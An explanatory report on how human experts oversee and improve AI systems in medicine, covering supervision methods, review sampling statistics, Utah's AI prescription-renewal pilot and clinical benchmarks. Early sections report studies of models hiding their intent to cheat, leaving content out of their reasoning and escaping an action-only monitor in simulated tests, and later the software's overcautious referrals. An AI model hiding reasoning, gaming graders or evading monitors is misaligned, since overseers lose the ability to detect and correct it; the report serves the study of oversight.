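Developers face a similar choice when they train a model. Outcome supervision rewards the model for a right final answer, and process supervision rewards it for each correct step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., DeepMind, 2022) compared the two on school mathematics problems. Both methods produced about the same share of wrong final answers, but getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on the steps or a grading model that imitated it. Among solutions with right final answers, the best system reduced the share with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

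The next year, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, for which people labelled 800,000 steps in solutions to competition problems. A grading model trained on those labels picked a correct solution for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers. Checking the steps seemed better for accuracy as well as safety.

Developers nonetheless turned largely to rewarding outcomes. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, mainly by rewarding final answers that a program could check. Its researchers had tried grading the steps in the model's reasoning but gave up because it was hard to define a step outside mathematics, it was hard to tell whether a step was right, and the model learned to exploit the grader. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a related danger in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for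 Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A model penalised during training for writing down its intention to cheat eventually learned to cheat without writing it down.

Models trained on outcomes still wrote long chains of reasoning, which reviewers could read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argued that the models did this partly because they had to. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer design, which can carry out only a limited number of dependent reasoning steps internally, so a long enough series of steps has to pass through the written text.

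In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the technical report behind the announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested could only solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

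Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers explicitly told them to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

A reviewer checking each step can therefore no longer assume that the model leaves a readable record of how it made a hard decision. A written explanation may still be accurate and useful, but a checkpoint is safer when it rests on something the reviewer can check independently. The pharmacist who compares "metformin" with the patient's own words doesn't need to know how the model arrived at the name. It is harder to judge whether a proposed dose takes proper account of kidney disease if the model didn't write out its reasoning, and the pharmacist may have to calculate the dose again.

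Reading only the actions has weaknesses too. AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, against an automated monitor that saw only the model's actions. In the least secure simulated environment, the model escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The test did not measure how often human reviewers would catch an escape, but human reviewers would be unlikely to do better at the speed agents work.

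### Comparing checkpoints with sign-off

None of these studies directly compared checkpoints with sign-off. ClinTraj compared kinds of feedback, using a model instead of a human reviewer. Penda compared checks during the visit with no checks from the tool. Its only evidence that later checks work less well is that clinicians were uncomfortable reversing themselves in front of a patient. Anthropic compared human approval of actions with an automated check.

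A direct trial would be quite simple for the medication service to run. It would randomly assign each question either to a checkpoint, where a pharmacist checks the identified drug and the patient's other medicines, or to sign-off on the finished answer, and count the harmful errors that each method misses. Both groups would need the same total pharmacist time for a fair comparison. The service would also have to count errors that begin after the last checkpoint, such as when the software looks up a warning correctly but leaves it out of its answer, because only sign-off can catch those before the patient reads the answer.

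## Reviewing every output, a random sample or the riskiest cases

A service that cannot provide 33 hours of pharmacist time a day has to choose which answers a pharmacist reviews, either at random or by how dangerous they look. Reviewing every answer gives the pharmacist a chance to correct each error before it does harm. Reviewing a random sample leaves most errors uncorrected, but it shows how often the system goes wrong. Reviewing the riskiest answers corrects far more errors per hour than reviewing a random sample if the risk scores are good, but it gives no information about the answers left unreviewed.

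The table applies the three rules to the medication service. Its figures are based on the assumptions that pharmacists review answers before release and catch 60% of the errors they read, and that 12 of the day's 20 errors are among the 100 answers the software scores as riskiest.

| Coverage rule | Answers read a day | Errors corrected | Errors that escape | What the service still doesn't know |
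|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 1,000 | 12 | 8 | Which errors its pharmacists overlook |
| Random 10% | 100 | 1.2 | 18.8 | Which of the unread answers are wrong |
| Riskiest 10% | 100 | 7.2 | 12.8 | How many errors the other 900 contain |

A fixed catch rate probably flatters full review, because reviewers are likely to be less alert when errors are rare.

### What a run of clean reviews proves

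Suppose a share p of the answers contain an error, and a pharmacist who never misses one reads n answers chosen at random. Each answer has no error with probability 1 − p, so the pharmacist finds no errors in all n with probability (1 − p)^n. When that happens, the usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would make this result less than 5% likely. The upper limit on p is therefore the value at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

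If a reviewer who catches every error finds none in 250 outputs, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If reviewers catch only a share c of the errors they read, the limit after n reviews with no errors found is 3/(c × n). With a 60% catch rate and 250 reviews, that limit is 2%, the same as the medication service's error rate. A service with that rate, sending out 20 harmful answers a day, would pass this test about one time in 20. Doctors in the paediatric trial caught 27% of the wrongly expanded abbreviations, so the limit for those errors would be 4.4%.

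Showing that errors are rare takes many reviews. To show that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who catches every error must check 3,000 answers without finding one, and a reviewer who catches 60% of errors must check 5,000. For one in 10,000, both numbers are ten times as large. Finding a single error in n reviews raises the upper limit on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so with one error in 250 reviews, the rate could be as high as 1.9%, before allowing for errors the reviewer missed.

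These limits depend on how many outputs an expert reads and very little on what share of the total they make up. A random sample of 250 is about as informative for a service with five million answers as for one with 5,000. A rule such as "10% of decisions", which the EDPS gives as an example for log audits, therefore suits large operators better than small ones. A clinic with 200 decisions a month would review only 20, and if the reviewer found no errors in them, the clinic's error rate could still be as high as 14%.

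The arithmetic also holds only if the reviewed answers resemble the later ones. The first few hundred people to try a new service may be younger or healthier than those who follow. If the developer changes the model, the system is partly new, and the earlier clean reviews are weaker evidence about it.

### How long a sample takes to find a fault

An audit can also reveal a new fault. Suppose an update to the medication service causes 10 errors a day, perhaps by dropping the alcohol warning from some answers, and pharmacists audit a random 10% of answers after release. A pharmacist who reads a faulty answer has a 60% chance of noticing the problem, so the audit has a 6% chance of catching each error. The chance of missing all ten on the first day is 0.94^10, or 54%, which leaves a 46% chance of catching at least one. Over five days, with 50 faulty answers, the chance of catching at least one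 rises to 95%.

By then about 50 patients have received a faulty answer. Pharmacists who read every answer before release would almost certainly catch a faulty one on the first day, and would stop about six of the ten every day after that. But a pharmacist working through a queue might put the missing warning back six times a day for weeks without telling anyone. An auditor whose job is to explain errors could trace the fault after seeing one faulty answer.

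Sampling is a poor way to catch rare faults. With these figures, a fault has to cause about 49 errors before the audit has a 95% chance of catching at least one, and at one error a week that takes nearly a year. If one of those errors could kill someone, the service should review every answer of that type.

### Utah's phased release

An operator can use these rules in sequence, reviewing everything at first and less as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals. The state has suspended enforcement of some licensing rules so that software from Doctronic, a health technology company, can renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the service went live in mid-December 2025. The state announced it on 6 January as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal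 decisions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks a prescription database for a newer version of the prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent lab tests. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

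The state published the contract as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, it has signatures from October 2025. The contract divides the physicians' review into three phases.

| Phase | When a physician reviews | Share reviewed | Length under the original contract |
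|---|---|---|---|
| One | Before the pharmacy receives the prescription | Every decision | First 250 patients |
| Two | Afterwards | Every decision | Next 1,000 patients |
| Three | Afterwards, in monthly checks | 5–10% of renewals | The rest of the pilot |

Published accounts differ on the first threshold. In January, *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy, gave it as 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Two months later, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gave it as 250 patients. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but each medication group now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. The FAQ gives no date for the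 change. The office must also approve each advance.

The new rule is much better for finding faults that affect only one kind of drug. Under the old rule, the 250 patients were spread across about 190 drugs. If 3% of them took blood thinners, physicians would have reviewed only seven or eight of those renewals before the software began sending them out on its own. Finding no errors in eight renewals is still compatible with an error rate of about 31%. Under the new rule, physicians review 250 blood thinner renewals first. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health. If those are the groups, the total number of reviews before release rises from 250 to at least 2,250, and the less common groups may take a long time to reach 250 each.

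Accounts of the later phases also conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the contract requires review of every decision in phase two and introduces sampling only in phase three. The contract is the more reliable source. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) described the same order to the state's medical licensing board in April 2026, and the only change to the phases that the state has listed since then concerns the move out of phase one.

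Phase one is the pilot's latest phase on public record. The state's April letter placed it there, and Fierce Healthcare still did so seven months into the partnership. The state's later answers to common questions do not give the current phase, but they give the original term as October 2025 to October 2026 and say that any continuation requires a decision by the office.

Reviewing renewals afterwards is less dangerous than reviewing a single large dose afterwards. A physician who finds a bad renewal the next day can still call the pharmacy or the patient, who may have taken one of 90 tablets. If physicians noticed no errors in phase two's 1,000 patients, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.3% if they catch every error, or 0.5% if they catch 60% of them.

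### What Utah's first reviews found

In May 2026, the state released results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed those cases. The agreement rate rises to 97% if approval by either physician counts.

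For every 1,000 requests, the software recommended 720 renewals. The reviewing physician accepted about 655 of these and questioned about 65. The second physician agreed with the software in about 43 of the 65, and neither physician approved the remaining 22 or so.

The 97% agreement rate should carry less weight than the 91% rate because second physicians looked only at the disagreements, so their opinions could raise the rate but never lower it. If they had also read the 655 accepted cases, they would probably have questioned some of them.

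Doctronic's own physicians did the rating. Even if they were conscientious, they were judging their company's product, using information that the product had collected. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, pointed out in May that the system depends on what patients tell it, and that patients leave things out, sometimes deliberately. A physician reading the resulting file would have trouble noticing what was missing. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

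The 9% is not an error rate either, because asking for a blood test first doesn't mean the renewal would have hurt anyone. Doctronic graded the disagreements on a published scale of medical risk, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that all of them fell between no risk and "minor-to-moderate risk". About three months into the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, adds that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement between reviewers is a sensible benchmark because physicians do differ, but two physicians reading the same incomplete file can agree and both be wrong.

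The contract names agreement with physicians as a benchmark but gives no number. Utah was stricter with a later pilot, in which Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement over Legion's first 250 requests, all of which a physician reviews before release, and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fail the first test, although the two companies may not count agreement in the same way. A company could still pass the first test with four disagreements in 250, and its true rate of disagreement could then be nearly 4%.

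The software sent the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. Reviewers thought this was right in 69% of those cases and overly cautious in 31%, or about 87 of every 1,000 requests. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. If the system approved all 87, the share of requests renewed without a physician's prior approval in the later phases would rise from 72% to about 81%. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

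### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the service had gone live. In a letter dated 20 April 2026, it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that every refill calls for a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Without one, it said, patients may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, and the members present at its May meeting voted unanimously to ratify it.

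The state refused the next day. It argued that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill, so the pilot already met the standard of care. It also pointed out that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that patients must still see a physician, in person or remotely, at regular intervals.

This only partly answers the objection to phase one and has little bearing on what comes later. A physician reviews each case, but only by reading a file, and the studies of sign-off give little reason to assume that this catches most errors. In phase two, the prescription goes out before any physician has looked at it, and the case for safety then depends on the results of phase one. The state's better argument is that it can stop the pilot or hold it back if those results are poor.

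The evidence from before the launch was limited. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study co-written by the company's founders. In 500 urgent-care consultations, the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time, but renewing a long-term prescription is a different task. The Stanford commentary criticised the limited evidence and, in March, the absence of any plan for independent evaluation. It also warned that patients could lose useful contact with their doctor, since physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring people in for check-ups.

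The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. In October 2026 Utah approved three more health pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

### Routing and learning to defer

Doctronic's software routes a case to a physician in response to triggers such as conflicting information, signs of a complication or a newer prescription in the database. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. Other systems calculate a score for each output and route by that score.

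The simplest risk score for an output is the system's estimate of how likely the output is to be wrong, but this leaves out how much harm the error would do and whether the expert would notice it. The expected benefit of a review is roughly p × c × L, where p is the probability of an error, c is the chance that the expert catches it, and L is the harm the error would cause. A review is worthwhile when this product exceeds the cost of the expert's time.

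Suppose patients send the medication service photographs of loose pills, and the software misidentifies 20% of the blurred ones. A pharmacist looking at the same photographs might correct only 10% of the mistakes, so 100 reviews would fix two errors. On questions about drug interactions, the software is wrong 10% of the time and the pharmacist corrects 80% of the mistakes, so 100 reviews would fix eight. A rule based only on the software's confidence would send the pharmacist the photographs. If the errors are equally harmful, the pharmacist should review the interaction answers instead, and the software should ask the patient for a sharper picture.

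In learning to defer, a term from *Predict Responsibly* by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), developers train the system to make this comparison. They give it past cases with the correct answer, the system's answer and the expert's answer, and it learns to pass the expert the cases where the expert is likely to do better. These records are hard to get. If the expert has only seen hard cases, there are no expert answers for the easy ones, and the comparison goes out of date when the model improves or a different pharmacist takes over.

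### Breast screening in Sweden

The best measured example of routing is the Swedish screening trial, in which some radiologists worked with AI support. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report its full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*.

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on the more suspicious images the software marked the areas that raised the score.

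Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, so about one examination in ten had a second reader.

The radiologists with AI support still found more cancers than those without it. Some cancers are found between screenings, usually because a woman notices a symptom. Gommers and colleagues added these to the cancers found at screening and calculated that screening caught 80.5% of the total with AI and 73.8% without. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance.

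The number of cancers diagnosed between screenings is a more informative measure than the share caught at screening, because screening can find slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Finding these raises the share caught without preventing any harm. The trial is therefore good evidence that radiologists could skip almost half of their readings without missing more cancers, but weaker evidence that the new arrangement prevents serious disease.

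The scores and marks are a more likely reason than routing for the extra cancers found, because they showed the radiologists where to look. Routing probably doesn't explain them, since removing a second reader cannot by itself reveal a tumour. The trial changed both at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

Radiologists read every mammogram in the trial, including those with the lowest scores, and routing determined only how many radiologists read each one. The result supports assigning second readers to the highest-risk cases. The trial did not test Utah's plan for phase three, in which most renewals will go out without a physician reading them.

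### When reviewers choose for themselves

If an operator sets no rule for which outputs to review and there are too many to review them all, reviewers make up their own rule. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, observed this in workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists, all experienced graders. An AI system had marked 82 answers to test questions, and the participants had 20 minutes to check the marks, or about 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a human overseer.

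Most participants started by re-marking every test and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four groups later called this inefficient and said its goal was unachievable. One participant admitted slipping back into old grading habits because the page looked like an ordinary exam.

On reflection, every group preferred to check a subset but disagreed about which one. Some wanted to check the extremes, such as full marks, no marks or unusual answers, because they expected the AI to do worst there. Others wanted to check borderline cases, where a wrong mark could fail a student. One participant who focused on unfair fails found the work more satisfying than the rest of the group did. Another, who had looked for undeserved full marks, felt bad about taking points away. Some participants suggested checking whatever was easiest or most fun.

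When the groups designed their own screens, all four added ways to sort or group the answers, and several wanted the AI's confidence displayed. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each test so that people wouldn't go back to grading everything. Leaving them out would be a problem wherever each output must be approved.

The study didn't count how many marking errors anyone caught, and a different time limit might have produced different habits. It still suggests that the operator should choose the subset rather than leave the choice to reviewers. The borderline fails are a good choice because the harm is greatest there. The only reason to choose the easy and enjoyable tests is that someone will read them. None of the four approaches that Faas and colleagues describe uses a random sample, so all of them could miss a confident mistake in an ordinary-looking answer.

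### Why a random audit has to continue

Routing fails when the system assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. If the medication service's software misreads "metronidazole" as "metformin" with high confidence and detects nothing unusual about the patient, the answer gets a low risk score and goes out without review. Routing 200 answers to reviewers instead of 100 may not help, because this answer could be near the bottom of the risk ranking.

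Choosing cases by rules that don't depend on the system's own confidence helps a little. The service could send reviewers every question about a child or a blood thinner, and every answer on which two models disagree. But models often make the same mistake. If both confused two common drugs in answering a question about a healthy adult, these rules would not send the answer to a reviewer.

Many of the cancers missed in breast screening are eventually found, so Gommers and colleagues could count them. Most services don't learn about their misses this way. For example, a patient who feels sick after a glass of wine may blame the wine and never write to the medication service.

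A random audit can estimate how many errors are in the answers that are not routed to reviewers. Suppose the pharmacists read the 100 riskiest answers each day and also a random 50 of the other 900, which contain eight errors. They will notice an error in the random 50 only about once every four days, but over 30 days they will read 1,500 of these answers and notice about eight errors. Allowing for the 40% of errors they miss, the service can estimate that there are about eight errors a day among the 900, with a plausible range of 3 to 16. Without the audit, it would know only that its pharmacists corrected seven errors a day among the routed answers, and it could easily believe that they were finding nearly all the errors.

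The pharmacists should not know which answers came from the random draw. If they know that the software rated an answer safe, they may skim it and miss errors that would show the rating was wrong. Developers can also use the audit records to retrain the routing, because the records include easy cases as well as hard ones.

Utah's third phase combines routing with an audit in this way, but the audit may be too small. If Doctronic handled 1,000 requests a month and kept renewing 72% of them, physicians would check between 36 and 72 renewals a month. If 1% of all renewals were wrong, there would be about seven errors a month, and physicians who caught 60% of the errors they read would take two to five months on average to catch the first one. A fixed minimum for each medication group, such as 250 reviews a year, would make the audit more informative while the service is small. The state could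 return to reviewing a percentage of renewals once there are more of them.

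## How expert ratings are used to improve the system

A random audit can show that the medication service's answers that no pharmacist reads contain about eight harmful errors a day, but that number will stay the same until someone changes the software. A rating loop is the process of using such findings to change the software and then checking whether the changes worked.

### One rating from start to finish

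Suppose a woman writes that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks how much ibuprofen she can take for back pain. The software gives the usual adult dose and suggests taking it with food, but doesn't warn that the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. The answer has a low risk score, so it goes out without review. A week later, it is selected for the random audit.

A pharmacist scores the AI's answer to a patient against a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. The criteria might be that the answer takes account of every drug the patient named, warns of dangerous interactions, gives a safe dose, and explains when to seek urgent help. The pharmacist marks the interaction criterion as not met. Separate verdicts on each criterion are more useful to developers than an overall score of two out of five, because a low score doesn't show what to fix.

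A second pharmacist, who can't see those marks, passes the answer on the same criterion because it ends with advice to ask a pharmacist about other medicines. A senior pharmacist decides that a general reminder is not enough when the patient has named the other drug. The ruling goes into the rubric so that the next two raters won't disagree on the same point.

Someone then has to classify the error. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) had oncologists label the errors in AI-written explanations for cancer patients. The labels recorded the type of error (factual, omission, irrelevant material or language), whether it concerned the patient's own details or general medical knowledge, and how severe it was. Under that scheme, the missing warning is a critical omission. The label describes only the answer, and the same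 omission can have several causes, so developers still need to find the cause before they can fix the system.

| What the software's records show | Likely repair |
|---|---|
| It never extracted "warfarin" from the message | Change the extraction instructions or add a checkpoint there |
| It extracted the drug, but its reference page lacks the interaction | Correct or replace the source document |
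| It had both facts and left the warning out | Instruct the model to put serious interactions first, and train it further if that fails |
| It still makes the mistake after these repairs | Change the routing so that a pharmacist sees every question about blood thinners |

The developers test the changed system on saved cases: this question, others like it, and several hundred ordinary ones that the old version answered well. They include the ordinary cases because fixing one problem can make other answers worse. For example, a system instructed to mention every interaction may bury the bleeding risk among six trivial warnings.

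Experts should score at least some of these results themselves. Pakull and colleagues gave their models an expert-written example to imitate for each section of a document. Most automatic scores improved, including one that measures overlap with an expert's wording. But oncologists who read the best-scoring model's documents found a critical error in 10 of 25 written with the examples, compared with 5 of 25 written without them. That difference could be due to chance, but the automatic scores did not reflect it.

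Before release, the new version can run on real questions without anyone seeing or acting on its answers. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, call this silent deployment. It shows how the system handles current patients, who may differ from those in the saved cases.

After release, the random audit continues. Suppose the fault used to affect 5 answers in 1,000, and pharmacists who catch 60% of errors now find no cases of it in 1,500 answers. By the rule of three, the rate is probably below 3.3 in 1,000. The repair has helped, but the audit can't yet show that the fault is gone.

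### Repairs with and without retraining

Most of the repairs in the table don't change the model. Instructions and source documents are text, so a developer can edit them in an hour, test the result the same day and restore the old version if the new one does worse. A single error with a clear cause can justify such an edit. Retraining adjusts the model's numerical weights, which usually takes many more examples and can change other behaviour unintentionally. Many operators also rent their model from another company, which may offer limited retraining or none.

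Retraining makes more sense for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as how cautious an answer should sound. The usual method is preference training. An expert sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to fit a reward model, a second program that gives each answer a score r. A common formula links the scores to the choices:

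P(expert prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that the expert prefers A is 50%. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by three points, the chance is 95%. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the experts' choices. They then train the AI system to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. A later method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the system on the comparisons.

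Preference training can be very effective. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

But a comparison carries little information. If both answers about ibuprofen leave out the bleeding risk, the system can't learn to include it from the pharmacist's choice between them, and may learn that the friendlier answer is better. With a rubric, the pharmacist would mark both answers as missing the risk. Developers can keep some of that information by using rubric scores as the reward instead of comparisons.

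OpenAI runs one of the largest expert feedback loops. According to *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 260 physicians have reviewed over 700,000 example responses. Their feedback becomes rubrics that researchers use to find where the models fall short. OpenAI credits recent progress to both better models and the physicians' work, but does not say how much each contributed.

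### CREOLA's loop for clinical notes

The effect of each change is easier to see in a much smaller loop at TORTUS, a London company whose software writes clinical notes from consultations. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues at the company described the work and its review platform, CREOLA, in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025.

The team tested 18 configurations of the software, each on 25 transcripts of simulated primary care consultations, which produced 450 notes. Fifty doctors reviewed the notes, with two assigned to each. They compared all 12,999 sentences in the notes with the transcripts and marked a sentence as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. They also checked the 49,590 transcript sentences and marked an omission wherever the note lacked something clinically relevant. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. When the two doctors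 disagreed, a clinician with more than 20 years' experience decided. The team used each round of results to choose what to try next.

Overall, 191 note sentences (1.47%) contained hallucinations, and the notes omitted 1,712 transcript sentences (3.45%). O'Kane and colleagues cite these rates, but they are averages over good and bad configurations, so they don't describe any one product. The comparisons between configurations are more informative. All of the changes were to instructions and workflow, with no retraining of the model.

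| Change | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised instructions, including style rules (experiment 3 to 8) | 4 to 1 | 24 to 10 | 114 to 74 |
| Extra step that extracts facts before writing (experiment 3 to 5) | 4 to 25 | 24 to 47 | 114 to 188 |
| Successive rewrites of the instructions for structured notes (experiment 6 to 11) | 4 to 3, including minor ones | 61 to 0 | 130 to 54 |

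The second change is a good argument for re-testing. Every kind of error increased when the system extracted the facts first and then wrote from them, even though this sounds safer than doing both at once. That configuration produced 25 of the study's 84 major hallucinations, and the team dropped it.

Some of these gains are more convincing than others. TORTUS advertises a 75% reduction in major hallucinations, but the count fell only from four to one, which could easily be chance. The fall in major omissions from 24 to 10 is less likely to be chance, and the fall from 61 to none is far too large to be explained by chance. Even so, finding no major omissions in 25 notes is consistent with major omissions in up to about 11% of notes overall.

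The team also tuned its instructions on a small set of consultations and measured the improvement on at least some of the same consultations, so the instructions may do less well on new ones. TORTUS reports that its refined system made fewer major errors than people do when they write notes, but it took the human figures from earlier research rather than comparing the two directly. The company says CREOLA now runs automatically on every note, which is a much weaker check than having two doctors read every sentence.

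### HealthBench's physician-written rubrics

The medication service's rubric applies the same criteria to every answer, so a rater who marks "warns of dangerous interactions" has to know which interactions are dangerous. A rubric written for one question can include the criterion "warns that ibuprofen with warfarin can cause bleeding", which someone without a pharmacist's training, or a program, can check. But experts have to write a new rubric for each case, so the method suits saved test cases better than live answers.

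OpenAI used this approach in HealthBench, a test it published in May 2025. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 scoring criteria. In one example from the documentation, an answer earns five points for explaining why a patient needs insulin. Answers can lose points for harmful content. An AI model, GPT-4.1, checks whether each answer meets each criterion.

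OpenAI released the successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It covers questions that clinicians ask, including requests for help with documents and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and repeatedly adjudicated each rubric over three phases (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, *HealthBench Professional*, 2026). The test has 525 cases from a pool of 15,079. In about a third of them, physicians were trying to make the model fail. Cases that were difficult for OpenAI's recent models are about 3.5 times as common in the test as in the pool.

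The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores at launch. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 out of 100 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Physicians with unlimited time and web access, but no AI, scored 43.7. These results call for caution because OpenAI wrote the test and ran its own models on it, although it chose cases those models found hard, which should have lowered their scores.

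The rubrics count specific points on difficult cases, so a score of 59 doesn't mean that 41% of the answers were wrong. Before launch, doctors also tried 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. That figure comes from a broad check of routine work, so it is more relevant to a clinician deciding whether to use the product. The rubric scores are more useful to a developer looking for something to fix.

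Rubrics can also credit the wrong things. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that HealthBench Professional adjusts for the length of an answer because it can affect automatic grading. A more serious problem is that a rubric can reward guessing. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 only the first 40 or so words of published hospital cases that normally run to about 1,080 words. GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in its list of ten in 42% of cases, but ranked it first in only 12%. Given a similarly short extract, it earned at least 80% of the points on four of five questions about treatment and next steps. Some of those questions revealed important details, but Buckley and colleagues also suspect that the rubrics reward good guesses. Training on such a rubric would teach a model to produce long, plausible lists.

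### Measuring disagreement between experts

Suppose two pharmacists read the same 1,000 answers and each flags 20 as harmful, but only ten answers are on both lists. They agree on 980 answers: the ten they both flagged and the 970 that neither flagged. Their agreement rate is high, at 98%, even though each pharmacist flagged only half of the answers the other considered harmful.

Kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

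κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each flagged 2% of the answers at random would agree on 0.02² + 0.98², or about 96.1% of them. The pharmacists' kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa compares two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups.

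In a pilot for the ClinTraj study of hospital decisions, Chen and colleagues asked ten people with clinical backgrounds to rate the same 50 errors by AI systems. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.16 on whether an error carried moderate or severe potential harm. If half of the ratings had been in that category, two raters picked at random would have agreed on 58% of the errors, compared with 50% by chance. One clinician's harm rating is therefore a poor guide to another's.

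Physicians agreed somewhat more on HealthBench's specific criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements of whether a response met a criterion. Most responses had two raters per criterion, and the raters disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Raters marked 77% of criteria as met, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, and kappa is a little under 0.4.

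Careless or unusually strict physicians caused few of the splits. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the rate of splits by only 0.06 percentage points. Consistent differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest of the variation came from the individual case, or from how a particular physician responded to it that day. An operator therefore can't expect to resolve the disagreement by replacing raters.

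Giving raters more information may reduce disagreement a little. The odds that raters disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. If raters keep disagreeing about doses, for example, a service could check whether they can see the patient's age and kidney function. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so many disagreements would remain.

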